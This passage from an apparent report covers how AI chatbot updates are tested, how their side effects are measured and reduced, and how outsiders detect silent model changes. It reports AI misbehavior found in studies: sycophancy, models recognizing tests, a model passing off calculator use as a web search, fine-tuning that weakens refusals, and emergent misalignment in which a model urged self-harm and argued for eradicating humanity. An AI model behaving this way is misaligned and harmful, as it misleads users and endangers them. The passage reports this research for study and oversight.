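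People can be attached to something that is bad for them, but the protest doesn't prove that GPT-4o was bad for the people who took part, many of whom wanted it for writing or other work. The objection also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI sold access to GPT-4o for another six months if it was too harmful to keep. If the model was safe enough to sell for that long, a few more weeks of notice would have added little risk.

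Harm is a better reason to shorten the notice period when the danger is immediate. Users didn't need two weeks' warning before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update of April 2025, which had been in use for only days. Replika's case was less clear. Luka had an urgent order concerning Italy and a good reason to keep minors away from sexual content, but it could have explained the change to adults elsewhere. It restored the feature for existing users seven weeks later, which suggests that it didn't consider permanent removal necessary for them.

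A developer can also try to keep what people liked while removing what was harmful. Persona vectors might let developers adjust sycophancy separately from other traits, but warmth and agreement may be hard to separate in practice. In more than a quarter of the #keep4o posts that gave a reason, users said there was no equivalent replacement, so OpenAI's newer models and style menus evidently hadn't satisfied them.

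### Promises about notice and old weights

Developers have made firmer promises to API customers than to people who use their apps. Anthropic promises in its API documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In November 2025, OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice that it would retire chatgpt-4o-latest from the API. ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice that they would lose GPT-4o, although Sam Altman had promised them "plenty of notice" when the model returned in August. Having software to rewrite and test justifies a long notice period for businesses, but someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for a year also has to adjust.

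In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express about future models. Preserving the weights allows the company to bring a model back, but doesn't keep it available to users. Anthropic did keep Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers after retiring it in January 2026.

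Some people posting under #keep4o asked OpenAI for something similar, or for weights they could run themselves. Publishing the weights would give users lasting access, but OpenAI would lose control of the model. The company would keep more control by selling access to a fixed snapshot through its API. Wu found that the latest dated snapshot of GPT-4o is from November 2024, and that OpenAI never offered one for the later versions it used in ChatGPT. API customers can therefore get a model called GPT-4o, but not the version that ChatGPT users lost in February 2026.

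## Testing an update and measuring its side effects

Some effects of an update are easy to miss because they are rare or turn up in subjects the developer never meant to change. Developers look for them in several steps, most of which bring the new version closer to real use.

### From test sets to rollback

A developer usually starts with fixed sets of test prompts that have known answers or grading rules. These are easy to rerun, so the developer can test the current model and every candidate on the same prompts. OpenAI has sets for math, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests that can block a release.

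Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, objects that fixed test sets don't reflect what users currently ask and lose their value with repeated use. If a developer keeps choosing the candidate that scores best on the same questions, its choice depends partly on luck. Models can also detect tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified almost all conversations from some traditional test sets as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

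Experts then try the candidate by hand. They can notice problems that nobody has written a test for, as OpenAI's testers partly did with GPT-4o in April 2025. But a few people can hold only a limited number of conversations, so they will probably miss a rare fault.

The developer can also run the new version beside the old one without showing users the new version's answers. OpenAI does something similar with past conversations. It removes the old model's reply, has the candidate write a new one, and uses automated graders to estimate how often various kinds of misbehavior will occur. After the release, it runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model to check how accurate the estimates were.

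In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on 20 kinds of misbehavior, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. In 13 cases, a problem became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while testing with prompts that had caused trouble before predicted 7. The simulation's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

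For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming nothing would change. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking," in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce. The method did better when behavior changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

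Balachandran's method runs the old and updated models on the same live traffic. When both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreements can change the accuracy. If the models disagree on 0.5% of questions, accuracy can't have fallen by more than half a percentage point, and nobody has to grade any answers. If they disagree more often, people grade a sample of the disagreements. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without any grading. The language models in these experiments had at most 1.4 billion weights and only sorted inputs into categories. The method doesn't cover open-ended chat, where two good answers rarely match.

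An A/B test on a small share of users is the first step that shows how people react to the new version, but it also exposes those users to any faults. The test measures what people like or do rather than whether the answers are right, so a faulty update can still do well, as OpenAI's sycophantic update did.

If the results look good, the developer gradually gives the update to more users and watches for trouble. A gradual rollout helps only if the developer pauses long enough to study each stage. OpenAI had already given its April 2025 update to all users when it decided that the update was bad.

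The developer's last safeguard is to roll back the update, which requires the old version and enough computers to run it. This prevents further bad answers, but it can't help people who have already acted on one.

### What a small trial can't rule out

Suppose a developer tries an update in 30,000 conversations and finds no bad cases. If the true rate of bad cases is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding none is:

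(1 − p)^30,000

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 1 in 10,000. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. But a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 10,000 bad cases in 100 million conversations. In general, a trial of n conversations without a bad case leaves room for a rate of about 3/n:

| Conversations without a bad case | Highest rate still plausible | Bad cases this allows in 100 million conversations |
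|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

Real trials usually provide weaker evidence than this calculation implies. If 500 people produced all 30,000 conversations, the developer has learned little about everyone else. The calculation also holds only if the developer recognizes every bad case, which is doubtful for harms that develop over months.

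OpenAI says its simulations can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Behavior just below that rate would still occur almost 500 times in 100 million messages. To find rare but severe harms, developers therefore have to search for failures deliberately, as red teams do, rather than wait for them to appear in a sample.

### Answers that get worse while the average improves

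A developer who looks only at average scores can also miss common faults, such as negative flips, where the new model gets wrong an input that the old one got right. In an example from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

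Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared small models from the same two generations on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, but many questions moved in the other direction:

| Change from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably better | 306 | 15.3% |
| Reliably worse | 254 | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 1,440 | 72.0% |

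"Reliably" here means by more than Cacioli's estimate of random variation. The typical change among these 560 questions was nine answers out of ten, which is hard to attribute to chance, though not every reliable decline was a complete flip.

When Cacioli randomly swapped the labels "old" and "new" as a check, he often got as many declines as the 254 he had observed. This doesn't seem to be evidence against the individual losses, because swapping the labels doesn't alter the size of any change. The check seems to test only whether gains and losses were evenly balanced.

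The losses also varied by subject. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse at law, so a law firm that upgraded because of the higher average might have been worse off. Many tests ask each question only once, which is a poor way to find such changes. In a similar comparison of two Llama models, this method missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

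Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the flips by all inputs, while Sheng and Lu divide them by the inputs the old model got right. If the old model got 500 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 50 of those wrong, the rate is 5% by the first method and 10% by the second.

*MUSCLE* (2024) found flip rates above 60% in some updates, and more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Some of its tests scored summaries on a continuous scale, where even a tiny decline can count as a flip, so a high rate doesn't always mean users would notice a difference.

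### Reducing negative flips

Several methods reduce flips by keeping the new model close to the old one. *Positive-Congruent Training* does this during training by rewarding the new model for matching the old one's predictions, especially where the old one was right. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead mixes the two models' weights after training:

final weights = a × new weights + (1 − a) × old weights

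A smaller value of *a* preserves more of the old behavior but also more of the old mistakes. *MUSCLE* trains a small addition to the new model, which Cacioli reports reduced flips by up to 40%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to keep an image classifier's score for the right category well above its scores for the others, so that a slight shift in the scores doesn't change the answer.

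A developer could also keep the old model and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for a way to identify such requests in six updates of open-weight models. The new model's confidence identified them best on multiple-choice questions and simpler math. For harder math and programming, measuring how differently the two versions rated the same text often helped, but no signal was best in every case.

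Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of about three more correct answers on 164 programming problems (1.8 percentage points). The old model corrected some of the new model's errors but also failed some problems that the new one had got right. Sheng and Lu also chose the risk signals after seeing the results, so a developer using this method on a new update would probably do worse.

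### Declaring an update's scope in advance

A developer can count negative flips only if it knows the right answers, which it rarely does for real conversations. The count also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) instead ask whether an update changed only what its developer meant to change. This also matters to regulators who accept changes declared in advance.

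Before training, the developer writes down which inputs the update may affect, such as medical questions. It then publishes a hash of this declaration, a digital fingerprint that lets others detect any later edit. After training, the original and updated models answer the same real questions. Every decision that changes outside the declared scope counts as leakage, even if the new answer is better. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers, because it only compares the two models.

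If developers could choose the scope afterward, they could include whatever had changed and report no leakage. They could also declare a scope that covers everything, so Usama and Qadir want them to report the scope's size.

Let m be the share of inputs in scope, s the share of in-scope decisions that change, and λ the leakage, meaning the share of out-of-scope decisions that change. Then:

total change = m × s + (1 − m) × λ

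In one experiment, Usama and Qadir trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 medical questions. Medical questions made up 18.4% of the test traffic. The update changed 22.1% of the model's decisions on these and 9.9% of its decisions on everything else:

0.184 × 0.221 + 0.816 × 0.099 ≈ 0.121

For 10,000 questions, that works out as follows:

| | Medical questions | Other questions | Total |
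|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,840 | 8,160 | 10,000 |
| Changed decisions | 407 | 808 | 1,215 |

Only about a third of the changes were in the declared scope, because most of the questions were outside it. A question outside the scope was less than half as likely to show a change as one inside it.

Average accuracy on the out-of-scope questions rose by 1.1 points. Usama and Qadir's figures imply that 4.4% of these answers went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and 2.2% from one wrong answer to another. A developer looking only at the average would have missed about 270 negative flips.

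A check of total disagreement, like the first stage of Balachandran's method, doesn't suit this kind of update. The intended medical changes affect 4.1% of all decisions, so the update would fail a 2% limit even with no leakage.

### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir repeated the experiment with a legal update and a "policy" update, which taught models to file science and technology news under business. They used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. Across the models they tested, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that changed after the medical, legal and policy updates were within the update's intended scope.

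Some of this change would happen without an update. Servers process requests in batches, and a different batch can cause tiny rounding differences that change a close decision. Rerunning the unchanged Qwen model in different batches altered 0.7% of its decisions. The medical update altered 9.9%, about fourteen times as many.

The policy update achieved its goal but had the widest side effects. It changed 21.8% of Qwen's decisions on other subjects and lowered accuracy there by 10.5 points. In the training examples, "Business" was always option C and "Science/Technology" was always option D. The model had partly learned to prefer the letter C, and more than 80% of the changed decisions on other subjects switched to that letter. Shuffling the options during training reduced the share of changed decisions on other subjects to 7.9%. A developer that tested the update only on news articles would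 have missed the mistake.

An update's subject was a poor predictor of which decisions would change outside that subject. When Usama and Qadir had a language model judge which questions fell under the declared subject, its scores predicted the out-of-scope changes about as well as chance. For the medical and legal updates, the old model's uncertainty predicted these changes much better. More than half the decisions changed where its uncertainty had been very high, compared with less than 0.5% where it had been very low. A short trial run of the update also predicted the changes well.

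### Training the new model to match the old one

The remedy that worked best, which Usama and Qadir call anchoring, gives the new model two goals during training. It should learn the new material, but on other prompts it should assign nearly the same probabilities to the possible answers as the old model did:

training loss = error on the new task + β × difference from the old model on the anchor prompts

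Training tries to minimize this loss. The difference is measured with KL divergence, a standard measure that is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. A larger β holds the new model closer to the old one. The anchor prompts don't need correct answers, so a developer can use ordinary past traffic.

With β set to 1, anchoring cut leakage by at least two-thirds in all six main cases. For the medical and legal updates, the intended effect is the gain in accuracy. For the policy update, it is the increase in the share of science and technology articles filed under business.

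| Model and update | Leakage without anchoring | Leakage with anchoring | Intended effect, without and with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 2.2 and 2.2 points |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 8.1 and 6.9 points |
| Qwen, policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 82.7 and 84.3 points |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 and 2.5 points |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | 8.8 and 11.7 points |
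| Llama, policy | 30.5% | 2.7% | 83.1 and 83.9 points |

On a larger set of medical questions, anchoring reduced Qwen's gain from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

The older methods for reducing flips did worse. Scaling the policy update down to a quarter of its size, a form of weight interpolation, cut its effect roughly in half and still left more than 4% leakage. Matching the old model's answers on the training questions reduced leakage to an acceptable level only when the pressure to match was so strong that the policy update had almost no effect. That makes sense, because the developer wants to change the answers to those questions.

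Usama and Qadir also worked out when a developer can certify an update, which means concluding with 95% confidence that its leakage is below a chosen limit. By the 3/n rule, a developer can rule out leakage above 2% if it tests about 150 out-of-scope questions and none of the answers change. But that holds only if the developer decides in advance when to look at the results. In a simulation, a developer that kept checking and stopped at the first good result wrongly approved 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the limit, instead of the intended 5%. Tests that allow continuous checking need at least 172 unchanged answers.

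With suitable settings, all six anchored updates in the table passed at a 5% limit after 200 to 1,750 questions, while none of the six passed without anchoring.

Small side effects can add up when a developer updates a model repeatedly. After four successive ordinary updates, 19.0% of Qwen's decisions outside all the declared scopes had changed, as had 41.1% of Llama's. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%.

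### Where certification fails

These results come mainly from multiple-choice questions, where a decision is a single letter. On open-ended chat, Usama and Qadir could not certify any update, even at a 10% limit. The unchanged models couldn't pass either. Regenerating answers in different batches changed the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's answers and 11.4% of Llama's. In a long answer, one different word near the beginning can alter everything after it.

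Anchoring still seemed to help with chat. The ordinary medical update changed the substance of 42.2% of Qwen's answers, while the anchored one changed 24.3%, close to the background level. But Usama and Qadir used another language model to judge whether the substance had changed, and did not check its judgments against people's.

An average can also hide a serious local failure. In a test of editing, one anchored update taught Qwen 400 false facts. Its overall leakage was only 5.3%, but it changed about 90% of the model's answers to similar questions about other people and things. Usama and Qadir therefore recommend certifying important subjects separately.

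The models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights, and each update used at most a few thousand examples. Even the largest, a Qwen model, leaked about 7% after the medical update and 14% to 15% after the policy update. Anchoring didn't reliably bring Mistral, a third type of model, below the 5% limit.

Reinforcement learning on math problems had side effects of only 0.8% to 2.0% on multiple-choice questions in the two main models. But it changed the substance of about one in ten short factual answers, roughly twice the background level. These findings may not apply to commercial chatbots, which go through much larger rounds of post-training.

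### When harmless training weakens refusals

The medical update had little effect on whether models refused unsafe requests, but other harmless training can have a large effect. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

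Training on general instructions and answers weakened refusals in most cases, but training on math problems or medical exam questions mostly didn't. After training on 1,600 general examples, a Llama model that had refused to explain how to rob a bank produced a plan, but it still refused when trained on the same number of math problems instead.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that math training substantially weakened safety in two models, including the same version of Llama. Differences in how the researchers trained the models may explain the disagreement. Cao and colleagues also found that refusals weakened after math training in one model, OLMo 2, so developers can't assume that training on a narrow technical subject is safe.

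Cao and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same training with a different random starting point. Compliance with harmful requests typically differed by 5 points between runs, and in one case by 26. A developer therefore has to test the version it plans to release, not one from an earlier run of the same training.

To test whether the fine-tuned models still recognized harmful requests, Cao and colleagues used probes, the small detectors that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. But just before the answer began, the gap between the two had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals.

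The models still contained the information but refused less, so repairs should probably target the step between recognizing a request and refusing it. *RefusalGuard* tries to protect the internal structure behind refusals during training, and reports much smaller safety losses with competitive math scores.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehavior

Weaker refusals matter when someone asks for something harmful, but in emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task starts giving harmful answers to ordinary questions about other subjects. Betley and colleagues, who published their results in *Nature* in January 2026, discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity.

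The flawed code alone doesn't explain this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misbehavior disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The paper traces the effect to a persona-related pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training reduced broad misbehavior from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a copy of the model that hadn't been fine-tuned produced misbehavior. This is strong evidence that the pattern contributes to misbehavior in the model studied, and it fits the earlier work on persona vectors.

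In the broadest recent replication, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training. If a model shows a behavior at rate r before training and r′ afterward, its score is:

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

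A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The two newest models were the least affected, but the training method reached fewer parts of Qwen3.8 than of the others, which may partly explain its low score. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so lost ability may explain some of its bad answers.

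Domingues and colleagues also found that a common test, made up of eight questions from the original study, misses some of these changes. The eight models trained on insecure code averaged zero on it, even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Most of these datasets contained deliberately bad answers, which a careful developer would try to avoid. But researchers have also produced emergent misalignment through reward hacking, which developers encounter in ordinary training.

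It is less clear how easily a developer can reverse the effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on sound advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough to repair it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They tested only one model, mostly on one subject. Still, a developer that finds broad misbehavior after an update would be safer restoring the old weights than adding a few good examples and releasing the model again.

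## What outsiders can learn about an update

A developer can run the old and new versions of a model side by side before releasing an update. Outsiders usually have only the chatbot's answers and whatever the developer publishes. They can often tell that a service has changed, but they seldom learn what changed or why.

### The 2023 study of GPT-4

The best-known outside study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were, so guessing would get about 50% right. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

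GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to four. The researchers had asked it to think step by step, which the March model did, but the June model usually just answered yes or no. Asking for reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June.

An earlier version of the paper tested only the 500 primes. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported its result, a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%, which looked like the loss of a skill. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite." In their view, neither model had checked for factors, and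 the update had changed only which way GPT-4 guessed.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it does in response to a particular prompt (its behavior). Fine-tuning can bring out some capabilities and suppress others. A model that scores lower after an update may therefore still have the ability being tested but need a different prompt to show it.

The larger test in the final paper supports much of this objection. The June model called about 99% of the numbers composite. If the March model still recognized 97.6% of the primes, its overall score implies that it recognized about 70% of the composites. That seems much better than Narayanan and Kapoor found, but they had left out numbers with factors below 30. Chen and colleagues chose composites at random, and about two-thirds of the composites in their range end in an even digit or a 5. The March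 model could therefore have identified most of the composites it got right by checking the last digit.

A change in behavior can still do damage. The June version of GPT-4 often added text around its computer code, and Chen and colleagues counted these answers as failures because they no longer ran as programs. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this is a poor measure of programming ability, but a company whose software ran the answers directly would have had a broken product. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker and thought "the biggest story here" might be the lack of release notes.

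### Comparing answers from two dates

Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing two models, because OpenAI offered the March and June snapshots under separate names. A change is harder to detect when the name stays the same. A different answer to the same prompt proves little, because models generate text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but setting it to zero doesn't remove all the variation. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of the same models, with this randomness turned off. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies.

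An outsider therefore has to compare whole collections of answers to the same prompts from two dates, as Kröger and Barkett did with Grok.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. The distance between the old and new collections is then:

D = S(old) + S(new) − 2 × S(mixed)

S(old) is the average similarity between two old answers to the same prompt, S(new) is the same for two new answers, and S(mixed) is the same for an old answer and a new one. Suppose two old answers share 12 tokens on average, two new ones also share 12, and an old and a new one share 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model hadn't changed, D would be close to zero.

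As in Kröger and Barkett's test, the tester shuffles the answers to see how far apart the collections could be by chance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled collections are at least as far apart as the real ones, the tester concludes that something changed. This rule limits false alarms to about 5% of comparisons.

In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues tried to detect watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, their test detected the typical change 77.4% of the time. It could also detect from Wikipedia-style answers that a model had been trained further on computer code, another sign that narrow updates affect answers on other subjects.

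In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each an API service running a particular model. Nine companies were offering four of Meta's Llama models this way. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and 11 of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang is a cofounder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers say they didn't share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.)

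These researchers could use the published weights as a fixed reference. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has the weights of their main chatbots, so a tester has to compare new answers with the service's earlier ones. Someone who starts testing only after users complain has no earlier answers for comparison.

Cai and colleagues examined how well existing tests detect when a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Programs trained to recognize a model's writing style did no better than guessing when the substitute was a quantized copy of the original. Ordinary benchmarks barely helped either, since quantizing one Llama model lowered its score on a general knowledge exam only from 78.2% to 77.8%.

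Model equality testing also did much worse here than in the original paper. It detected fewer than 20% of the substitutions on smaller models. On larger models, when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the substitute, the test flagged substitutions no more often than it raised false alarms. A developer that tries an update on a small share of users in an A/B test creates the same kind of mixture, so outsiders could easily miss the update at that stage.

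### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

A tester has to keep checking a service to find out when it changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly model equality tests would cost $146 a year for each endpoint. Two newer methods cost far less because they examine only the first token of each answer.

Some APIs return the answer along with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" several times and average these numbers. The averages can reveal a change that doesn't show in the text, such as a token's probability falling from 60% to 57% while it remains the model's usual choice.

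This works only if the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text. It looks for "border inputs," prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer. At a temperature of zero, tiny rounding differences decide between them, so the same prompt sometimes gets one answer and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, so one of the answers stops appearing.

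To find these prompts, the researchers send short random inputs three times each and keep those that get different answers, called border inputs. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers per input.

The detection score in this table is the chance that a test rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

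| Method | What the tester compares | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model equality testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens to 25 prompts | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token after "x" | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | First token of the answers to five prompts | $2.20 | 0.90 |

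The score for border inputs comes from a later experiment with more models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. In that experiment, a version of model equality testing with the temperature set to zero scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Both experiments used altered copies of open-weight models with at most 9 billion weights, and many of the changes were extremely small. Model equality testing might do better on larger changes that users would notice.

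Cheap tests can also produce many false alarms. If two tokens are exactly tied, three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. All five prompts will do this together only about once in a thousand checks:

(1/4)^5 ≈ 0.001

Combining several prompts makes the test much more reliable. Frequent checks, however, produce many false alarms. A tester who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and checks every hour can expect about 438 a year. The researchers who tracked log probabilities reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead describes a system that adds up evidence over time, using statistics that stay valid however often the tester checks.

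In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Using border inputs, they found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected the name of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. Without such confirmation, outsiders can't tell how many of the other alarms were false, or how many changes the tests missed.

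### Why detecting a change doesn't reveal its cause

New weights, an edited system prompt, quantization or different computer chips can all alter a chatbot's answers. The tests detect the difference but usually can't identify which of these caused it. Clues to the cause are rare, but in one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same while the text attached to them changed, which suggests a superficial change in the software that converts tokens into text.

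Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers what had happened. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

A detected change may not matter to users. Log-probability tracking can sometimes detect a single step of fine-tuning, which might not noticeably affect conversations. A tester who detects a change has to run more specific tests to learn whether the model has become less accurate or more willing to help with something dangerous. Release notes and published system prompts can narrow down the cause.

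Even a very sensitive test can miss an important update. The prompt "x" is unlikely to trigger a biology classifier, so this kind of monitoring could easily have missed the change when Anthropic replaced one in August 2026. It would probably also miss a router that changes models only when a user seems distressed. These tests cover only the API, not the app.

### What providers disclose

Outsiders would need fewer statistical tests if developers documented their updates well. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates nine developers on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, safety evaluations and related practices. The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, though Meta's API was hard to access during parts of the study. Abraham and Bucknall also rated seven companies that host other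 developers' models. Six scored three out of four points, and Fireworks AI scored two.

None of the nine developers gives outsiders a way to verify that the system it serves is the one it evaluated. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main," but API customers can select a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't say which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest. Its system card for Opus 4.7 says the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, but outsiders still have to trust that the API serves the same weights with the same prompt and classifiers.

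Seven of the nine developers publish numerical results from safety tests, but they don't link those results to the service itself. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. That makes it much easier to identify exactly what someone tested, although customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

Cai and colleagues suggest going further with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which software and weights it is running. This slowed their server's token output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. Customers would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The proof would cover only what runs inside the protected area, so a developer could still change a classifier or router outside it.

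A model's name may reveal little about the model behind it, as DeepSeek's releases show. After ten documented releases under the name deepseek-chat, DeepSeek (2026) announced in April that it would retire the name on July 24. Until then, the name pointed to V4 Flash. Customers who switched to the new name, deepseek-v4-flash, got another change that summer, when DeepSeek repeated the model's post-training and updated the API but not its app. DeepSeek later retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed its name to V4.1 Flash.

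DeepSeek announced these changes, but the name "deepseek-v4-flash" alone doesn't identify which model produced a result. Researchers can look that up only if they also recorded the date.

Outside testing may also violate a provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that may restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it in some cases. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have broader rules against using their services to compete with them, which might or might not apply to an independent audit. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a rule in July 2025, and news reports mentioned benchmarking as one of the concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a university.

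One person scored all the providers. A coauthor checked the scores against the evidence but didn't score the providers independently, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The finding that no developer offers a verifiable link is more reliable, because a single counterexample would disprove it and the researchers searched for one. The scores measure only what companies disclose, so a company with a low score might still manage its updates carefully.

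### When developers should disclose or retest

Rules for AI developers often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific. The last column of this table shows how they apply to earlier cases.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do | A case it might have covered |
|---|---|---|---|
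| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation | Fable 5's narrower biology blocks in August 2026 |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the documentation | The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, router, tools, reasoning effort or similar parts | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period | Claude Code's lower reasoning effort in March 2026 |

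The component trigger, which calls for a published entry whenever part of the system changes, is the easiest to apply because the developer knows when it has edited a prompt or replaced a classifier. It would also cover many changes that don't alter the model's weights. But it doesn't separate important changes from minor ones, so a company that constantly retrains its classifiers could publish hundreds of entries, and readers might overlook the few that matter.

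Drift is a better guide to what users experience, though the result depends heavily on the prompts. A set of math and coding questions would probably not have revealed the flattery in GPT-4o's answers. The limit on drift also has to allow for normal variation. In Usama and Qadir's tests of open-ended chat, regenerating answers changed the substance of up to a fifth of them, so a low limit would set off the trigger even when the model hadn't changed.

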